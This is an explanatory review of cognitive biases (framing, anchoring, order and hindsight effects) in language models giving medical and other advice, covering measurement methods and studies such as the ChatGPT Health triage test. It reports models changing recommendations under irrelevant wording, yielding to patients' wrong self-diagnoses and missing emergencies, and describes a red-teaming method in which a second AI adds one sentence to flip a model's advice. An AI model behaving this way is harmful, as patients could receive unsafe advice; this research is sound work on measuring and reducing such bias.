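# Consequences of cognitive biases in language models used as advisors and decision agents

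## What a cognitive bias in a model's advice is and how it is measured

A language model is an AI system trained on a large body of text to answer written prompts. Patients, investors, recruiters and lawyers ask models for recommendations, and some organisations let models make decisions. A model is an advisor when a person reads its recommendation before deciding, and a decision agent when its output takes effect without a person reviewing each decision.

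A cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect it. For example, a model's advice or decision can depend on whether a leaflet counts survivors or deaths, or on which of two applicants comes first. The term comes from the psychology of human judgment. When applied to a model, it describes the model's behaviour without any claim about its inner workings.

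### Bias and noise

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and this variation should be distinguished from bias. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that at each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. A procedure called a decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In the paper's toy example, a customer-service system handling a refund dispute can look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). Raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The system usually looks up the order, but in about one run in five it escalates the case, even though the request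 is the same.

A setting called temperature controls the scatter by dividing the scores before the conversion. In the same example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading option's probability to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 45%. At zero, the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, but the answers can still differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. All the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The texts differed because the server's load varied. The number of requests a server processes together changes the order of the arithmetic, which changes the rounding.

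Noise is random variation around a set of probabilities, and bias is a shift in the probabilities themselves. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but not the bias. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute for averaging because it can hide or exaggerate a bias. If a change of wording raised the probability of a one-word "yes" from 40% to 49%, every answer at temperature zero would still be "no", but a rise from 49% to 51% would change every answer to "yes". *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a true-or-false test in which switching to temperature zero tripled the variance of the estimate and moved its expected value from 2/3 to 3/4.

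### Three tests of invariance

The definition of bias depends on the phrase "should not affect". *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) makes this phrase precise by treating a bias as the violation of a symmetry standard, meaning that the result changes in response to something that should have left it the same. For advice, three such changes matter most.

One way to test for a bias is to describe the same facts in different words and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the change is called a framing effect. For example, minced beef that is 75% lean is also 25% fat, yet people rate it as tastier under the first label. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981), which includes its best-known demonstration. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other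 has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option. When the first programme is instead described as 400 certain deaths and the second as a one-third chance that nobody dies, most prefer the gamble.

Another test adds an irrelevant detail, which should not change the answer. A traveller should guess the same weight for a suitcase whether their locker is number 10 or number 90. Anchoring occurs when a number, an opinion or a first impression influences a later judgment more than its value as evidence justifies. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman reported spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asking what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for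 accuracy did not reduce the effect. The same test can detect the halo effect, in which one good or bad feature affects the assessment of unrelated features, as when neat handwriting raises the mark for arithmetic.

The remaining test puts the same items in another order. A diner who hears three dishes read out should not choose differently because the waiter listed the fish first. If the choice changes, that is an order effect, called primacy when it favours the first item and recency when it favours the last. In an example from the 1974 paper, school pupils had five seconds to estimate a product whose true value is 40,320. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. Tversky and Kahneman explained the gap as anchoring on the first few multiplications, so the same result can be called both an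 order effect and anchoring.

Measuring two further biases requires a calculated benchmark. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. According to *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), the usual sign is refusing a gamble that makes money on average, such as a coin toss that wins 110 dollars or loses 100. Refusal alone is weak evidence of loss aversion, since general caution about risk also leads to it. Overextrapolation means expecting recent results to continue more than the data justify. Tversky and Kahneman also set out the statistical rule used as the benchmark here, which is that a forecast should stay closer to the average when the outcome is less predictable.

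### The paired-vignette experiment

Researchers usually measure a cognitive bias with a vignette, a short written case with two or more versions that differ in one detail. They give the model each version in a separate conversation and compare the answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) has a model play a marketing manager who must set a budget for promoting a new service, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, so any consistent difference between the answers comes from that question. Large surveys such as *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), which covers 45 models, use the same kind of comparison.

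Famous experiments make poor vignettes because a model's training text may have included them and their answers. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) therefore changes the names, contexts and numbers of published cases. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) keeps the wheel-of-fortune experiment as a check but leaves it out of the rankings.

A hypothetical case illustrates the usual measures of bias. A patient asks a model about a knee operation. In one version of the prompt, 10 of 100 patients have a complication, and in the other, 90 of 100 have none. The model answers each version 100 times and recommends the operation 40 times for the first version and 60 times for the second.

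The difference is 20 percentage points. A difference in percentage points is the easiest measure to read, and *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for choices between a safe option and a gamble. Two of its six models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points between "lives saved" and "lives lost" wordings. All six models answer directly. The paper cites other work in which reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, were largely insensitive to this kind of framing. Chance also produces gaps. With 100 answers per version, the 95% confidence interval around the 20 points runs from about 6 to 34. With ten answers per version, it would run from about −23 to 63, which is too wide to show a real difference.

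The odds of a recommendation are the number of recommendations divided by the number of refusals. They are 40/60, or 0.67, in the first version and 60/40, or 1.5, in the second, so the odds ratio, the second divided by the first, is 2.25. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The measure suits models because, when a model chooses between two single tokens at temperature 1, the odds depend only on the difference between the tokens' scores. An odds ratio of 2.25 corresponds to a shift of 0.81 in that difference. The same shift raises the recommendation rate from 40% to 60%, but from 1% to only 2.2%, so an odds ratio doesn't show how many recommendations changed unless the starting percentage is also given.

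The flip rate, or share of decisions reversed, requires many different cases. Suppose the 40 and 60 recommendations come from 100 patients, each with one answer per version. If 20 cases go from no to yes and none goes back, the flip rate is 20%. If 30 go to yes and 10 go to no, the totals are the same but the flip rate is 40%. The flip rate therefore includes shifts that cancel out in the average, but it also includes noise. If the model recommends the operation to every patient with a probability of 40%, two runs of an identical prompt would disagree in 48% of cases (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), even without bias. Comparing that prompt with one that yields 60% gives a flip rate of 52%, which may look alarming by itself, although the 20-point bias adds only four points to it.

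For this reason, a flip rate needs a baseline. *BiAxisBias* (2026) compares three rewordings of an item with three identical repeats. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) shows that noise can look like bias without such a baseline. When a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged texts, corrupting words at random reversed 11% to 12% of its verdicts. Across repetitions, the corruption created the appearance of bias in 253 to 288 cases and erased it in no more than four. The signal is much clearer in other studies. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measured how far cues in the prompt shifted answers to political questions, and even in its noisiest condition, the scatter across repeated runs was only about a fifth of the shift.

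### When a shift is not an error

A shift that survives these checks is systematic, but it is harder to settle whether it is a fault. Tversky and Kahneman held that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice. Sher and McKenzie (2006) replied that researchers had not worked out what "equivalent" means. "85% survive" and "15% die" are logically equivalent, since neither can be true without the other. But speakers do not choose between such descriptions at random, so their choice can give the listener information. People are more likely to call a cup half empty if it used to be full. When asked to describe a research team's record to a manager, they described it in terms of successes more often for a strong team than for a weak one.

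Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give a short proof that speakers' habits of wording carry information. Let C be a fact that matters to the choice, such as that a treatment is better than its alternatives. If speakers use wording A more often when C is true than when it is false, then by Bayes' rule C is more probable after wording A than after wording B. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all treatments are better than their alternatives, and that doctors use the survival wording for 80% of the better ones and 40% of the rest. A patient who hears "85% survive" should put the chance that the treatment is better at 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20), or two-thirds. After "15% die" the chance is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30), or a quarter, so the patient would be wrong to ignore the wording. On this view, responding differently to two descriptions counts against the listener only if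 the descriptions are "information equivalent", which requires that the speaker's choice between them support no inference relevant to the decision.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), who defend this argument, concede in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that it is not well established for problems like the 600 lives, where both programmes carry the same wording and it is unclear why that wording should favour either. They argue that a person facing such a problem may have no settled preference between certainty and a gamble, in which case neither choice is wrong. That excuses a chooser more readily than an advisor, because if the considerations favour neither option, a good advisor would tell the patient so rather than recommend one according to the phrasing. The inference also depends on cooperation between speaker and listener. In an experiment by Leong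 (2018), speakers who were competing with their listeners stopped choosing frames by reference point, and the listeners stopped drawing inferences from them.

Whether a model should respond to the wording of a statistic depends on whether the wording carries information. Suppose a surgeon who knows the alternatives writes to a patient that "15% die within five years", and the patient pastes the letter into a model. A somewhat less favourable recommendation is defensible, because the surgeon's wording is weak evidence that the treatment compares poorly with the alternatives. But if the prompt mentions that hospital software prints every result as a death rate, the same shift is an error, because the wording carries no information about the treatment.

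Models learn from text whose writers chose their words for reasons, so some sensitivity to framing may be a by-product of learning real regularities. When an experimenter assigns wordings at random, the wording no longer carries information about the facts, but the prompt usually gives no sign of this. Evidence of error is therefore stronger when the detail is visibly arbitrary, like the spin of a wheel or an alphabetical list. The 87% in the budget vignette is less clearly arbitrary, since a manager could take such a question as a hint about what is expected. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), a set of 3,000 vignettes, treats both an applicant's name and a degree from MIT or a state university as irrelevant. Few people would defend a shift caused by the name, but many recruiters would regard the degree as evidence.

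### From a shifted answer to a consequence

McKenzie and colleagues distinguish errors, which break a norm in a laboratory task, from mistakes, which lead to bad results in real conditions. Whether an error in a model's advice is also a mistake depends on the stakes, how close the case was, and who reviews the answer.

A model's choice is easiest to change when the model is almost evenly split between options, as the odds ratio showed. These cases also vary the most between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that run-to-run variation hardly matters for probabilities near 0 or 1 but is significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If two treatments are about equally good, changing the choice does the average patient little harm. But a model can also be evenly split because it lacks knowledge, even when the medical evidence clearly favors one treatment. A trivial detail then determines whether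 the model recommends the right one.

Human review affects how many of the shifted answers are acted on. If 1,000 patients ask the knee question, a shift of 20 percentage points means 200 more recommendations to operate. If 70% of patients do what the model recommends and the others decide independently of it, there will be 140 more operations. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, would raise that number. With a decision agent, all 200 take effect, and later steps can build on them. In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, a different first action returns different information, which becomes part of the prompt for the next decision.

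## Framing, order and hindsight effects in medical recommendations

In experiments that keep the clinical facts the same, a model's medical recommendations can change a great deal depending on which statistic the prompt quotes, which symptom comes first, and whether it includes the patient's outcome. A patient or doctor who describes a case to a model has to choose a statistic and an order, and someone who asks it to review past care usually knows the outcome.

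### Ten biases in GPT-4 and Gemini

The standard reference is *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024). The researchers used short clinical cases to test OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, for ten cognitive biases. Petrova (2025) describes the procedure in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. Each bias had one case in two versions. The researchers told the model to answer as each of 500 invented clinicians, who differed in specialty, years of experience, gender and place of practice. Each persona answered both versions of all ten cases in free text, for a total of 10,000 answers.

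In the framing case, GPT-4 recommended surgery for lung cancer in 75% of answers when given survival statistics and in 12% when given the matching mortality statistics, a gap of 63 percentage points (odds ratio 22). Earlier studies that gave physicians a similar case found a gap of 34 points.

Another case tested the effect of the order in which symptoms and history were presented. The patient was coughing up blood and had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. When the description mentioned the blood first, GPT-4 always included pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, among the possible diagnoses. When the description mentioned the lung disease first, only 26% of answers included an embolism. Writers may put what they consider most important first, so the order could justify ranking the embolism higher or lower. It hardly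 justifies leaving the embolism out, since the patient coughs up blood in both versions. An embolism can kill, and a doctor who relies on a list that omits it may not test for it.

Hindsight bias means judging an earlier decision by an outcome that nobody knew at the time. GPT-4 rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of answers when the patient later died, and in none when the patient recovered. Poor care makes death more likely, so a death can be evidence of poor care if little else is known. The death is much weaker evidence when the reviewer already has an account of the treatment, as GPT-4 did in both versions. A hospital that used such a model to review deaths would find fault with care that the model would have accepted after a recovery. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, a survey on acute care, reports the same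 bias in physicians. It suggests that fuller records could make the bias worse, because reviewers may search them for signs that confirm the bad outcome, such as an unusual heart tracing.

GPT-4 mostly avoided base-rate neglect, the error of ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test result. If one person in 1,000 has a virus and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, nearly all positive results are false. Unlike the surgery question, this problem can be solved with a formula. GPT-4 accounted for the base rate in 94% of answers to one version and 93% to the other. Clinicians often get this kind of problem wrong.

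Gemini differed in showing no framing effect in the lung cancer case, and some of its biases were the opposite of human ones. In a case about giving in to pressure, for example, it was less likely to order a test when someone had asked for it. A hospital therefore cannot infer one model's biases from another's.

### The comparison with physicians

Wang and Redelmeier concluded that the biases were generally larger than those of practising clinicians. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the 500 personas were 500 prompts to one model and worked much like repeated runs. The family physician personas were slightly more biased and the geriatrician personas slightly less, but the differences were not statistically significant. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 63-point difference would run from about 58 to 68, but it would apply only to one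 model and one case.

Some physicians in a real group would have firm views on lung surgery and would give the same answer under either wording. If half the group were firm and the wording shifted the other half's recommendations by 68 points, the group's average gap between wordings would be 34 points. A larger gap for GPT-4 than for a group of physicians therefore doesn't show that wording affects GPT-4 more than it affects an undecided physician.

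The human figures came from separate studies with their own participants and wording. A better comparison gives people and models the same material. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* did this with 198 students and four scenarios, one of them a disease outbreak. Before choosing, participants could open information cards about matters such as cost, timing and side effects. Students who opened no more than one card chose the safe option 19 percentage points more often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios. Without cards, the models' gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points. The models' larger gaps agree with Wang and Redelmeier, but the students were not physicians. The students also saw the gain and loss wordings in different scenarios, so the subject matter may account for part of their gap.

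Testing each bias with only one case is another weakness, particularly when the case is famous. The lung cancer problem goes back to a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which *CogBias* (2026) cites as evidence of framing in medical decisions. GPT-4's training text probably included discussions of it, so a case about a less familiar operation might have produced a quite different gap.

### Framing in newer models

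Framing effects persist in models from 2025 and 2026, but they mostly change how firmly a model advises and seldom reverse its advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios, a quarter about health care and the rest about finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. Each scenario stated either the chance of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% or 80%) or the corresponding chance that it would not happen. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

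Changing the wording changed the answer in 32.4% of pairs across the four fields. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, 33% for GPT-5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 0.63% of pairs switched between "yes" and "no". The most common change, in 1,301 of 2,153 cases, was from "uncertain" under the favourable wording to "no" under the unfavourable one. Another 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". Noise explains only a small part of these changes. In a follow-up with three models, answers differed in 7% of comparisons between repeated runs of the same prompt and in 34% of comparisons between prompts with different wordings.

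The low rate of reversals does not necessarily mean that newer models are much steadier than GPT-4. Wang and Redelmeier reported the share of answers that recommended surgery, which does not separate hesitation from refusal. This difference can affect care, since a patient who reads "uncertain" has a reason to ask a specialist, while one who reads "no" may stop considering surgery.

Wording mattered most for treatments that were unlikely to work. On a five-point scale, the models rated an action as 0.54 points riskier under the unfavourable wording when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.11 points riskier when it was 80%. Human raters who did not know which wording the model had been given also judged that its answers conveyed more risk after the unfavourable wording. Patients considering a last-resort treatment would therefore be among those most affected by how the question is worded.

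Zhang and colleagues found that stating both probabilities cut the rate of changed answers in the three-model follow-up from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary noise. Telling the model to work out both probabilities for itself cut the rate only to 22.8%. A patient can state both by writing that 85 of 100 people survive and 15 die. Stating both figures also removes any hint in the writer's choice of wording, so the result does not show whether the models were making an error or a reasonable inference from the wording. It also does not show that the advice was correct, since most of the scenarios had no agreed right answer.

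Giving a model more information about the options is a less reliable way to reduce framing effects. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1's gap between the gain and loss wordings fell from 62 points without information cards to 4 points with four cards, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. GPT-4.1's improvement is hard to interpret because most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, which may have led the model to choose the safe option under both wordings.

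### Reasoning models and hindsight

Reasoning models avoid some of these biases, but hindsight bias has proved harder to remove. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested reasoning models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten cases and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians. One model reduced six of the ten biases. Four persisted across the models:

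- hindsight bias
- the post hoc fallacy, which credits a treatment with an improvement that merely followed it
- the decoy effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar one look better
- a preference for a single diagnosis that explains everything, known as Occam's razor

People make some of these errors too. *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* (Redelmeier and Shafir, 2024) surveyed 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians. Participants were more likely to continue a dubious treatment after a slight improvement, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence.

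The model that reduced six biases also gave inflexible answers. The study measured this inflexibility with Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two options. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of a case has a measured bias of zero, whether or not the answer is right. Consistent answers can also conceal a bias, because even a large shift in the odds barely changes a recommendation rate that is already close to 100%. Every model's answers differed significantly from the physicians' in every case. If a model always gives the same recommendation where physicians disagree, the patient cannot tell how open the choice is.

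Other evidence also suggests that reasoning improves accuracy more than it prevents bias. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* compared Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning versions on 1,273 clinical cases designed to test seven biases. Reasoning raised the odds of good performance about fourfold, but it did not consistently prevent bias in either model, and it made several biases stronger in Llama.

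Warning GPT models about cognitive biases does little to reduce them. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) added a sentence asking the model to keep cognitive biases and other pitfalls of reasoning in mind. The answers became 50% longer and discussed cognitive biases more than 100 times as often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%, and no bias disappeared. A reader could mistake the longer answers for more careful ones. Examples may reduce bias more than warnings do. In the study of Llama and Qwen, an instruction to avoid bias reduced the odds of a biased answer by about 40%, while sample cases of biased answers reduced them by 90% in Llama and 75% in Qwen.

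High exam scores are weak evidence that a model's medical recommendations resist framing, order and hindsight effects. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) put 193 questions for a British physicians' exam to GPT-5.2 three times in each of two modes. The fast mode answered 94.8% correctly and the reasoning mode 97.2%. The researchers then sorted the wrong answers by type of bias, but a wrong answer to a single wording of a question cannot show a framing effect. A model that answers every exam question correctly could still give inconsistent recommendations on cases without a settled answer.

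### Adaptive tests of medical models

Red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, produced the highest rate of changed recommendations. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 415 health cases. Each model first answered the original case. A second AI system then added one sentence to it, such as an appeal to authority, a mention of a recent case or an argument for defensive medicine, in which doctors act to protect themselves from blame. These sentences changed the recommendation in 81.1% of cases on average.

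That rate is close to a worst case, because the attacking system used the model's first answer to choose the sentence most likely to change it. *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a 2026 editorial in which Rodman and Zwaan object more broadly that vignettes built to lure a model into an error show that the error is possible, not how often it occurs in a clinic. Some of the added sentences also gave an opinion, so they changed more than the presentation. Opinions can be harmful in their own right, as RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports for confident but misleading statements added to radiology questions.

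Two other changes in the red-teaming study came closer to altering only how the case was presented. Rewriting the patient's account in another language, dialect or level of politeness changed the recommendation in 23.9% of cases, and adding emotion such as anger or anxiety changed it in 24.1%. Some of the shifts after added emotion may be defensible, since distress can be a symptom. The attacking system again chose the version most likely to succeed, and part of each figure may be noise. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied the order of the clinical facts, so their results don't show whether newer models would still omit the embolism.

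Cues that invoked cognitive biases had little effect on models' answers to standard exam questions but a larger effect on their answers to the health cases. Pan and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to ignore such cues in familiar exam language, but rely on shortcuts when a case is ambiguous and has no standard answer. If so, tests based on exam questions will understate bias in ambiguous cases, where patients and doctors are most likely to want a second opinion.

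## Anchoring on reassurance and self-diagnosis in medical advice

Patients who describe symptoms to a model often add an opinion, such as a friend's view that it is nothing serious or a diagnosis they are already sure of. Unlike a rewording of the same facts, an opinion can be new evidence, so it may deserve some weight. A model is anchoring only when it gives the opinion more weight than it deserves. In tests so far, a remark from a friend or relative changed a modest share of answers, mostly from one option that doctors accept to another. Older models made many more errors when patients insisted on a wrong diagnosis.

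### How much an opinion is worth

An opinion is evidence only if people are more likely to give it when it is true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients with certain symptoms need emergency care. Friends tell 80% of the patients who don't need it, and 60% of those who do, that "it's nothing serious". That makes 640 reassured patients without an emergency and 120 with one, so the remark lowers the chance of an emergency from 20% to about 16%. If a doctor would send anyone with a risk above 5% to hospital, the remark should not change the advice.

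Reassurance from a better-informed speaker deserves more weight. A sister who is a nurse and has seen the patient's earlier attacks might offer it in 80% of cases that are not emergencies but only 10% of those that are. Her reassurance would then lower the chance of an emergency to 3%, and different advice would be reasonable.

An opinion also loses value when the prompt already contains the facts behind it. If a friend is reassuring because the patient can talk normally, and the prompt already includes that fact, a model that gives weight to both counts the same evidence twice. Similarly, a self-diagnosis of migraine adds little to the list of symptoms if the patient found the word on a website, but it gives the model new information if the patient recognises the migraine from twenty earlier ones.

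A model makes an error if it follows weak reassurance when the facts clearly call for urgent care. This is harder to call an error when two levels of care are equally defensible, because even weak evidence can reasonably decide between them.

### The ChatGPT Health study

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of its chatbot that advises the public on health, including how soon to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days. They wrote 30 medical situations in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as laboratory results. Each of the 60 resulting vignettes ran in 16 conditions, which combined four details:

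- whether the patient reported someone's opinion
- whether the patient faced an obstacle to care, such as poor insurance
- whether the patient was Black or white
- whether the patient was a man or a woman

The test produced one answer per condition, for a total of 960. Each answer had to include one of four urgency levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

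Three physicians decided which levels were right. They accepted only one level for the half of the vignettes that were clear cases, and two neighbouring levels for the half that were borderline. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence* (2026), a supplement to the study, describes a borderline case in which a 45-year-old's left arm went numb twice in a week, for about 15 minutes each time. This can be a warning sign of a stroke, and the physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

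For borderline cases, the researchers counted shifts. The *Peer Review File* published with the study defines a shift as an answer that differs from the one for the unmanipulated version, in which a white man reports no opinion and no obstacle. When an opinion was reported, 32 of 240 answers shifted (13.3%), compared with 8 of 240 (3.3%) when none was. The 3.3% reflects ordinary noise and the other details, so the opinions account for a rise of about ten percentage points. This slightly overstates the rise, because the 240 answers without an opinion include the 30 reference answers, which cannot shift by definition. Excluding them gives 8 of 210, or 3.8%.

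### Why the odds ratio is 11.7

The study reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for these shifts (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). The crude odds ratio from the raw counts is much smaller, about 4.5, because the odds of a shift are 8/232 (0.034) without an opinion and 32/208 (0.154) with one.

The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* explains the difference. The 11.7 is a conditional odds ratio from a mixed-effects logistic regression, which gives each case its own baseline tendency to shift. It estimates how much an opinion multiplies the odds of a shift within one case. The crude ratio pools all the cases, which makes it smaller when some cases shift easily and others hardly ever do, even if every case appears equally often with and without an opinion.

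As a simplified example, suppose that all 40 shifts came from six of the 30 borderline vignettes. Each vignette has eight answers without an opinion and eight with one, so the six contribute 48 answers to each group. Eight of the 48 shift without an opinion, and 32 of the 48 shift with one. The odds of a shift are 8/40, or 0.2, without an opinion and 32/16, or 2, with one, which gives an odds ratio of 10. Pooling these answers with those from the other 24 vignettes, which add 192 unshifted answers to each group, lowers the ratio to 4.5.

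Both ratios are correct, but shifts became four times as common, not 11.7 times. For a typical user with borderline symptoms, the rise of ten percentage points is the more useful figure. The confidence interval is wide because the estimate is based on only 40 shifts, from vignettes based on 15 medical situations. One of the study's reviewers similarly noted that the study's 960 answers are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations have no effect.

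### Direction and safety of the shifts

The study's abstract describes friends and relatives who played symptoms down. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Eight of the 40 occurred without an opinion, so between 13 and 21 of the 32 shifts with an opinion were towards less urgent care.

This near-even split is hard to interpret because the methods section describes the opinions as false reassurance "or false alarm", and the reported totals combine the two. If all the opinions were reassuring, the split would suggest that they mainly made the answers less stable rather than pushing them in one direction. If many were false alarms, the shifts towards urgent care may also be anchoring.

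ChatGPT Health's advice also had limited room to become less urgent. In 12 of the 15 borderline situations, the physicians accepted either going to the emergency department or seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 73% of the time. When it did, reassurance could make the advice less urgent only by changing it to "within weeks", which the physicians considered unsafe.

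Of the 32 shifts with an opinion, 30 stayed within the levels that the physicians accepted. This is reassuring about harm, but the choice of cases made the result likely, because a move between two acceptable levels is acceptable by definition. For the patient with the numb arm, such a shift could mean seeing a doctor tomorrow instead of going to hospital tonight.

In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours, opinions had no significant effect. ChatGPT Health's advice was not urgent enough in 17.9% of answers when it was given no opinion (20 of 112) and 13.4% when it was given one (15 of 112). The researchers suggest that opinions matter less when clinical signs are strong. However, they counted any change in advice for borderline cases, but only insufficiently urgent advice for clear ones. Alarmed opinions that prompted more urgent advice would lower the count for clear cases, which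 could hide the effect of reassuring opinions in other answers.

A small test of newer models suggests that they can anchor even in clear cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the study's original prompts for two emergencies on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, describing each by symptoms and history alone. The emergencies were diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic, and a worsening asthma attack. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 32 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for ketoacidosis in eight of eight answers when the prompt included no opinion, but in one of eight when the prompt included one. For asthma, the count fell from five of eight to two of eight.

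If the opinion made no difference, a gap as large as eight against one would arise by chance about once in 700 tests. The result covers only one illness and one model, but it shows that a test of one product cannot establish that another will resist anchoring in clear cases. Ketoacidosis can kill a patient in the time they might wait for an appointment.

### The missed emergencies

The study's better-known result, which anchoring does not explain, is that ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24–48 hours in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%). All 64 concerned ketoacidosis or asthma, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The explanations often mentioned a warning sign but then cited a reassuring one, such as the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In a further test, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers about stroke, severe allergic reaction,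 meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

The format of the test also affects this figure. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the same four emergency vignettes without an added opinion. The models gave advice that was not urgent enough 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time when patient-style messages allowed free-text answers. Many of the free-text answers told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to hospital if a test was abnormal or symptoms got worse. These answers were scored as advice to see a doctor within 24–48 hours.

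Newer models also miss emergencies when the question contains no reassurance or self-diagnosis. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three models 50 high-risk questions about breathing problems (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*). The advice was not urgent enough in 8% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1.

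### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and misrepresents how it performs in real situations. *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company also told CNBC the product is meant for ongoing conversations in which users add context and ask follow-up questions.

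The 52% figure is open to a serious objection, because the study's prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose a level even if it would normally ask for more information. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues allowed free text, 37% of answers included a question for the patient, and 60% made more urgent care conditional on something the patient had not yet checked or reported.

The objection is weaker against the anchoring result, because the prompts with and without an opinion used the same format. A conversation might reduce anchoring, for instance if the model asks what the friend based the remark on, or increase it if the patient keeps repeating the opinion.

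### Patients who insist on a wrong diagnosis

Early evidence on self-diagnosis came from single prompts. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, introduced BiasMedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. They added one sentence favouring a wrong answer to each question. In one version, the sentence said the patient was convinced that medical sources supported that answer. Across seven such versions, GPT-4 lost about 5 percentage points of accuracy on average and Llama 2 70B about 20. The most damaging version said that most colleagues favoured the wrong answer, a professional opinion that would deserve some weight if they really held it.

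*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) turned 1,273 questions from the same exam into conversations. GPT-4o-mini played the patient, and the model under test played the doctor. The doctor model never saw the original question and had to learn about the case from the patient. After three rounds, it chose one of four answers.

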